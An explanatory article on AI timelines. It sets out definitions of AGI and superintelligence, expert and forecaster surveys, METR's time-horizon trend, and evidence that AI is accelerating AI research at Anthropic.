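# Is AI surpassing human intelligence a near-term personal worry for people alive today?

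## What exactly is being asked?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things that people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a piece of work. For decades, AI programs succeeded only at narrow tasks. The one that beat the world chess champion, for example, could do nothing else. The systems of the 2020s are far more general. Several companies are trying to build systems that surpass people at almost everything, and forecasters disagree by decades about when anyone will succeed. Many people want to know whether this will affect them or only their great-grandchildren.

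In this question, an event is near-term if it falls within the years a living person plans for, such as the length of a mortgage, a career or a retirement, so the cutoff depends on the person's age. An event thirty years away is near-term for a student choosing a profession, but for almost no one who is now 85. An event is personal if it changes that person's own life, health, income or freedom. Losing a job to a machine counts, as does dying in a catastrophe that kills everyone, but the fate of humanity in the year 2300 does not, however much the person may care about it.

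### Three dates

Someone who says AI will surpass people by 2035 could have any of three dates in mind. One is when a system first reaches some level of ability, probably inside the company that built it. Another is when systems at that level change the world outside the laboratories, with visible effects on wages, medicine or war. The third is when the change reaches a given person.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) blame much of the confusion about AI forecasts on people mixing up what AI can do with the effects it has. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The effects of an invention sometimes take decades to appear. American factories showed gains in productivity across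 the sector two to four decades after they first adopted electricity. First use, at least, can spread much faster, as when OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

The personal date need not come last. A translator can lose her customers years before any national statistic changes, while a pensioner on the same street notices nothing. Sarma and colleagues note that a dangerous ability can also cause harm before many people have access to it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post on the latest forecasts, Mowshowitz (2026) separates six clocks that people confuse. One runs to a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. If there is such a point, it could pass while most people's working days and bills still looked much as before.

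### What counts as surpassing people

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. Forecasters set the threshold differently, and Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions of AGI and related terms. OpenAI's founding charter refers to "most economically valuable work". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divide human thinking into ten domains and use tests from psychology to give each model a percentage score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Other forecasters prefer "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because this definition depends on AI's effects outside the laboratory, a person's forecast for transformative AI can be much later than their forecast for AGI.

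*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is a higher bar than AGI. The term is best known from surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Every task includes plumbing and nursing, and a machine that does a job well at ten times the wage would not count. Respondents had to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so a date for HLMI is when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them. Other writers use the term for much less, such as Sarma and colleagues, who use an older definition under which machines need only do most human professions as well as a typical person does.

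*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. People also use this term loosely. Mowshowitz says it typically means AI that could do approximately everything better than "you", which is a much less demanding standard. The difference matters for forecasts. The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance that, if HLMI arrives, vastly superhuman machines would follow within two years, and a 60% chance that they would follow within thirty.

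AI Impacts asked some researchers about HLMI and others about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, a gap of 69 years between two groups drawn from the same pool in the same month. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but the question was only about whether such machines could be built. As defined, the two milestones nearly coincide, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Perhaps respondents who pictured a whole job found it harder to imagine a machine doing it. This one survey can therefore produce a headline that experts expect machines to match people in 2047 and another that they expect it in 2116.

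### How to read a forecast

Forecasters call a prediction of when AI will reach a stated level a *timeline*. A proper timeline spreads probability over many years. AI Impacts built its timeline from three points per respondent. Half of the respondents named the years by which they gave HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth rising curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047.

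That crossing point is the *median* of the forecast, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. (Median can also mean the middle answer in a group of answers.) The median alone tells us little about the early years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2050. In the simplest forecast with that median, AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't arrived already. Counting from the end of 2026, that chance is about 2.8% a year, which means a 23% chance of arrival by the end of 2035 and a 12% chance of arrival after 2100. Another forecaster with the same median might think AGI requires decades of slow groundwork first, and give it only a 3% chance by the end of 2035. The two forecasts are very different for somebody deciding how to live over the next ten years, so it is worth asking forecasters for the year by which they give AGI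 a 10% chance as well as the year for 50%.

Some of the probability also belongs to the possibility that AI never surpasses human intelligence. Progress could stall permanently, or governments could ban the work and enforce the ban. A forecaster who takes this seriously will draw a curve that levels off below 100%. Surveys can obscure this possibility. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which excludes a major war or a collapse. It also fitted gamma distributions to the answers, and these curves always climb to 100% eventually, so its combined forecast assigns no probability to AI never getting there.

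Timelines are *short* when most of the probability falls within about five years, and *long* when most of it falls more than fifteen years away. The forecaster with the constant yearly chance has a long timeline but still puts nearly a one-in-four chance on the next nine years.

Some forecasters publish the spread of their forecast as well as the median. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from March 2026, forecasts the *time horizon* of the best AI at the end of that year. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, here 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40, so a result of 45 hours would have been surprising but would not have refuted the forecast.

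Hours are a convenient but uneven unit for this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### What AI can and cannot do in December 2026

AI has helped people solve problems that no one had solved before, in areas where a computer can check the result. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude, Anthropic's model. Mathematicians had tried and failed for more than 160 years to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language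 that lets software check every logical step. Several independent checking programs accepted it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof as correct. In September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). AI has advanced nearly as fast in software work. Early in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. By November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026), which cites the news site The Information. GPT-6 Astra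 can also fill in online forms, update customer records and test software on an ordinary computer. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of such computer work, at roughly 40 minutes a task.

At that score, AI still misses more than a quarter of the benchmark, and it does worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, added open-ended tasks to its measurements in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI in one task, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and models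 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, though the six included the two strongest models on Epoch's general ability index. In both trials an organisation's own staff set the standard, so the results apply more to research and analysis than to office work in general. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees the same weakness inside the AI companies. By Naam's calculation, the time horizons projected from benchmarks, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR (2026) also examined Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, before its release and found it substantially better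 at checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Machines that design better machines

Automating AI research gets so much attention because of an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good expected this to produce an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

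Researchers now call this process *recursive self-improvement*. AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better still. The process can start well short of Good's machine, since an AI that is excellent at AI research and poor at everything else would be enough. Good's argument doesn't include a date, but he thought the machine he described would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. The website Boys Who Cried AI lists that forecast among the failures. The missed date shows that Good underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but it doesn't settle what would happen after someone built it.

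The outcome depends on how strong the loop is. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Any link can be weak. Extra labour helps little if every idea needs a large experiment and the computers are already busy. Self-improvement of a sort has begun. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it was before. For an intelligence explosion, each round of improvement would also have to come faster than the one before. Davidson therefore separates the question of how soon AI will fully automate its own research from the question of whether progress will then keep accelerating. Reading METR's findings changed Davidson's view much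 more on the first question than on the second.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the second question matters. Suppose AI fully automates its own research at the start of 2030, and its ability then takes a year to double. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the tenth would be complete by mid-2034. If each takes 20% more time instead, the tenth would be complete at the end of 2055. Someone who is 50 in 2030 would be 54 in the first case and 75 in the second.

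## When do researchers and forecasters expect AI to surpass people?

Since 2023, groups' median forecasts for human-level AI have mostly fallen between 2030 and 2050. Within that range, people who work on AI safety or at the leading AI companies tend to give earlier dates than academics and professional forecasters. Nearly all of these groups answered before the Riemann proof and METR's report on Anthropic came out in autumn 2026.

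### An expert panel's forecast of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists who answer questions about AI in regular rounds. The Institute also surveys members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually on world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI.

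For this question, AGI meant a system on sale to customers that could beat a strong professional (90th percentile by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it could cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the Institute's summary instead defines AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That definition requires more skill but less breadth, so it is somewhat unclear exactly what the dates refer to.

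Because no instrument can detect AGI, the Institute asked LEAP's panellists for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. It also asked in which year they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047.

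Reports of this result tend to cite 2050 without mentioning that the years apply only to the 80% of cases in which the panel comes to agree this century. Including the other 20% gives an overall forecast with about a one-in-five chance of each outcome: AGI by 2039, between 2039 and 2050, between 2050 and 2065, later this century, or not before 2100. The overall median would then fall in the late 2050s. This forecast is rough because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

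Predicting when a panel will agree that AGI exists is also different from predicting when it will arrive. Experts could argue for years over a system that already met the definition, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2040 might reasonably answer 2044. The panel could instead accept an impressive but patchy system too early, though the requirement to beat professionals in *every* desk occupation makes that less likely.

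Answers to this style of question have been misreported before. In an earlier round, the Institute asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each of several scenarios as the best match for what had happened, then reported those shares as if they were probabilities. But a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, without giving rapid progress a 20% chance. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, described the mistake, and the Institute corrected both its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this error because panellists gave a probability and a year directly, though they still had to guess at one another's future opinions.

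### How researchers' dates have moved

The AI Impacts surveys go back further and reach many more people. In the first, in 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2061. The date had hardly changed in the 2022 survey, at 2060, but it moved up to 2047 in the October 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release.

For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals the year before. It reached 18,459 working addresses, offered payment, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The question about high-level machine intelligence drew 1,714 answers. Another 774 respondents got the question about full automation of labour, and the estimated date for that also moved earlier, from 2164 in the previous wave to 2116. An estimate that moves 48 years between waves can't have been very firm, so the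 direction of the change is more informative than either date.

As of early 2026, this was still the most recent large survey of its kind, according to Sarma and colleagues. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results only in October 2025, so answers from 2023 now circulate with a 2025 date. In a newer survey of AI researchers, reported in November 2026, more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That suggests many researchers think a major development is close, but a person can want a slowdown without having a particular year in mind.

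The researchers surveyed in 2023 and the LEAP experts surveyed in 2026 both put human-level AI 24 years away, in 2047 and 2050 respectively. The comparison is loose because the groups and the questions differ. LEAP's threshold leaves out physical work, which ought to make its date earlier, but it also requires a product on the market at a tolerable price and a panel's agreement. Still, the match is a reason to doubt the common claim that all experts have been expecting human-level AI sooner and sooner. The researchers' date moved sharply earlier once, after ChatGPT, and the best later evidence from a broad group of experts doesn't show a second such shift.

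### Groups that expect it sooner

In February 2026, the organisers of a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk polled the attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. The poll defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers used it. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Half of the respondents' dates for a 50% chance fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045, five years before the LEAP experts' median. Yet the definition covered physical jobs, such as those of builders, barbers and waiters, as well as office work. Several respondents said that physical jobs had made their dates later, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

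People in national security give similar dates. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess for AGI is 2032, with 90% confidence that it will exist by 2040. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a younger group, roughly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Unlike the 90% in the national security survey, this 90% is the share of respondents who named a date before 2040, which doesn't show how confident each of them was.

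Forecasts on public platforms have shifted the most. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probability forecasts and earn scores for accuracy, the expected wait for AGI has fallen from about 50 years to about five, counted from 2025, even on questions that require the AI to control a robot. Sarma and colleagues, who report this change, also found that as of early 2026, the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power were in the 2030s. Forecasters on these platforms are self-selected, and the definition of AGI varies by question. A question about "weak" AGI may require the AI to pass only a handful of tests, a much lower bar than LEAP's, which covers every occupation.

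The heads of AI companies give the earliest dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that by 2026 or 2027 there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". A few weeks earlier, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, had said that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compares both statements with LEAP's results. Musk's deadline passed a year ago, and Amodei's is a year away. Sarma and colleagues note that in early 2026 leaders of the top laboratories were still predicting AGI within one to four years.

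Their employees have made a similar but more cautious statement. In July 2026, 1,171 people at the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. According to the statement, the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Another signatory, Shengjia Zhao, went further, commenting that the laboratories are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Most signatories signed only the shared text, which gives no date for AGI.

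### Why the groups disagree

Part of the gap comes from the questions. The extreme case is the 69 years between the two AI Impacts milestones, but even with a single definition, Sarma and colleagues find that how the question is asked can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different phrasings, partly to measure this effect. The answer options can also matter. One reader of titotal's post complained that the baseline scenario in that LEAP round already assumed faster progress than several other forecasts did, which made a sceptic's answer hard to interpret.

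The same survey answers can also yield several defensible dates, depending on how analysts process them. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an analyst found that taking the middle response instead of averaging everyone's curves changed the combined forecast a great deal, while fitting more flexible curves changed it very little. The analyst had very low confidence that using the middle response was an improvement.

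The choice of respondents matters at least as much. A person who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to build a career on making it safe, whether or not that person is right, so a meeting of AI safety leaders will include few people with that view. Critics of the February poll made this point, and added that the organisers had recruited heavily from one circle within the field. AI Impacts avoided this bias by surveying a much broader group, researchers who had published on any branch of machine learning. But a specialist in medical image recognition, for example, may never have thought hard about when machines will be able to do everyone's job.

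Interviews from August and September 2025 show that the AI companies select people too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research and what might hinder it. Seventeen researchers described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole projects. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself.

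They disagreed about how hard the path would be. Company researchers mostly thought that steadily improving existing methods would be enough, while academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs. Fifteen interviewees distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and many of them thought deciding would be harder to automate. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce a field-changing idea, partly because even human experts can't recognise one in advance. There were exceptions in both groups. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe. Because each group was small and an AI model sorted the answers into categories, the study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view.

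Both sides told Field and colleagues that their surroundings shaped what they could comfortably say. In universities, one professor explained, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said that bringing up an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics have also watched decades of AI promises fail. At the companies, managers encourage such conversations, and the people who apply for jobs already believe in the technology. The companies also have to raise enormous sums from investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. These pressures encourage skepticism in universities and enthusiasm at the companies, but they don't show which group is right. They do mean that agreement among forty colleagues is much weaker evidence than agreement among forty people who reached the same view separately.

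Company insiders see things that outsiders don't, so money can't be the whole explanation for their early dates. One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people in the laboratories remember what the systems could do two and four years earlier, and which objections from those years turned out to be false. The gap between what insiders and outsiders see may also grow. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The usual reasons given for keeping the models internal were that a release would help competitors and that computers serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. If companies do keep them internal, forecasters who rely on public products will always be judging from somewhat outdated models.

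Even this leaves some disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They disagree about how to weigh the evidence, for example whether success on checkable tasks will carry over to messy ones, and a better-worded survey wouldn't settle that.

### Answers from before the autumn

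Every survey with a clear date here is at least half a year old, which is a long time in this field. On 8 May, while the LEAP round was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. The panel's median forecasts for the best result by the end of December were between 3 and 4 hours. Some panellists presumably submitted their forecasts before METR published that result, and none of the panel knew of the mathematical proofs or of METR's report on Anthropic.

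It is hard to say how far those events would have moved them, but LEAP's experts had not changed their minds quickly before. In the summer of 2025, and again in this round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. Among the people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Those are small changes for nine months in which AI improved a great deal. A panel that had seen the autumn's results would probably give a date earlier than 2050, but its past answers give no reason to expect a jump to 2030.

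Individual forecasters have moved their forecasts much further. After METR's report, all the forecasters who publish with the AI Futures Project came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, according to a round-up of such changes by Mowshowitz. Some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

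These revisions are real evidence, since several of the people making them had publicly expected slower progress. But a list of people who changed their minds is a biased sample, because those who read the same report and kept the same date have little reason to announce it. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. One reason to lean towards the earlier dates is that most groups have recently underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly all of them had been too slow.

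### What counts as a long timeline now

Timelines described as "long" have become much shorter. *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, an April 2025 essay by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, noted that well-known sceptics who accused AI companies of hype were by then talking about human-level AI in ten or twenty years. A decade earlier, that would have been a bold forecast. Toner concluded that even the sceptics' dates called for urgent preparation, and that people were wrong to take "not in the next few years" to mean "not for a very long time".

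The surveys mostly support her view. In 2016, a researcher who expected human-level AI in 2045 was predicting it about 16 years earlier than the combined forecast. In the February 2026 poll, 2045 was the latest date that any of the 59 safety leaders gave. That group was far more worried, so the comparison exaggerates the change, but the broader groups' forecasts have also moved earlier, by less. The LEAP experts still expect AGI to take a long time, but they see roughly a one-in-five chance of it by 2039, when a person who is 50 today will be 63.

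## Why do some expect it within a few years?

The case for a date before about 2030 is that AI's abilities have improved along steady trends for several years, and AI now does a large part of the work of AI research. The extra research labour should make the trends steeper, so extending them unchanged would give too late a date. The trends are well documented, and the evidence that AI is speeding up research became much stronger in November 2026, when METR published what its staff had found inside Anthropic. People who accept both points still disagree about how far AI can speed up its own development.

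### The trend in task length

The best-known trend is METR's series of time horizons. METR records how long skilled people take to finish a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so an AI with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours.

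METR used to estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. Its revised series, Time Horizon 1.1, showed much faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, put the new rate at about ten times a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. The post argued that this boost would fade once such practice took up a sizable share of a company's computing. The slowdown hadn't arrived by November. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, still about ten times a year, and the best models' horizon as roughly a work week.

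A work year is about 2,000 hours, or fifty 40-hour weeks, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes between five and six doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach year-long tasks in the summer of 2028. If progress slowed to the old rate of seven months per doubling, AI would get there in early 2030, only about a year and a half later.

The measurement errors examined so far have little effect on the forecasts. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact, even though some tasks had few attempts, some people failed, and METR had to estimate the time for tasks at which nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for all of this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error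 in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current rate, though, an error of that size shifts a forecast date by only about four months. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

The unevenness Fithian found also matters less for recent results, because the best models passed the half-hour mark some time ago and difficulty rises fairly steadily above it.

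The choice of tasks is a more serious weakness. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. This fits the gap Naam found between benchmark projections and the AI companies' own work, where OpenAI's horizon at 80% success was only about 12 minutes at the start of September. Naam made little use of data from Anthropic, which hadn't published the same kind of detail, so Anthropic may be far ahead of the others.

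### What METR found at Anthropic

Until the autumn, most of the public evidence about Anthropic's research came from Anthropic. The company reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Even good code is only useful here if it leads to better models, so METR looked at how fast the models themselves were improving.

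METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing used for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

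METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The baseline is the average over those nineteen months, not the pace "a year ago", as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported.

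The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

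The shape of the acceleration is also open to argument, because there are so few models to plot. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fitted the points quite well. The difference between a jump and a faster rate matters because a company might make a one-off jump by training a much bigger model, and that wouldn't mean another jump will follow. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was only a jump. The unreleased models rule that out, but only METR and Anthropic know much about them.

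METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

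Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

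Bot Mutiny lists further reasons for caution. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could cost it access in future. However, Mowshowitz observes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so it is hard to attribute the finding to confirmation bias.

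*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its review of Anthropic's report, thinks the company already has. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

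### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if progress has doubled, each researcher must be getting much more than twice as much done, because labour is only one input to research, and research is only one input to a better model.

A model's abilities depend on how much computing goes into its training and how efficiently the training methods use it. Cotra multiplies the two to get "effective compute". METR was confident that training computing hadn't sped up, so better methods have to account for the whole speed-up. Suppose that methods and computing each used to supply one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing still supplies one, methods must supply three, or three times as much as before. If methods used to supply twice as much as computing, they must now supply 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra thinks methods are improving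 about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as they were, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers find better methods by testing ideas, and the tests also need computing. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments are about equally important, and combines them using a Cobb-Douglas function, a simple formula from economics. This makes the pace of progress in methods proportional to √(labour × experiment computing). If experiment computing stays on its old trend, AI would have to multiply labour by four to double the pace and by nine to triple it.

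That is only enough to start the acceleration. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new improvement takes more work than the last. In the past, steady hiring and growth in computing made up for this. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates that, after several months of this acceleration, the uplift at Anthropic is now about 10, though it could be substantially more or less. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported about 12.

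An uplift of 10 would be as if everyone at Anthropic could think, read, type and hold meetings ten times as fast. That would achieve more than having ten times as many researchers, since a team of ten gets much less than ten times as much done as one person. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls this kind of speedup "serial labor acceleration". In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026, he considered the claim that Anthropic's AI had produced an acceleration of 4. He thought it very unlikely, but wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it. Seven months later, 4 was the bottom of Cotra's range for the uplift needed just to start the acceleration.

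The argument for a very early date is that the uplift will keep growing as the models improve. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She is right to call it naive, because it assumes that no new bottleneck will slow the process, and the published evidence is most incomplete on bottlenecks.

### Forecasts for 2027

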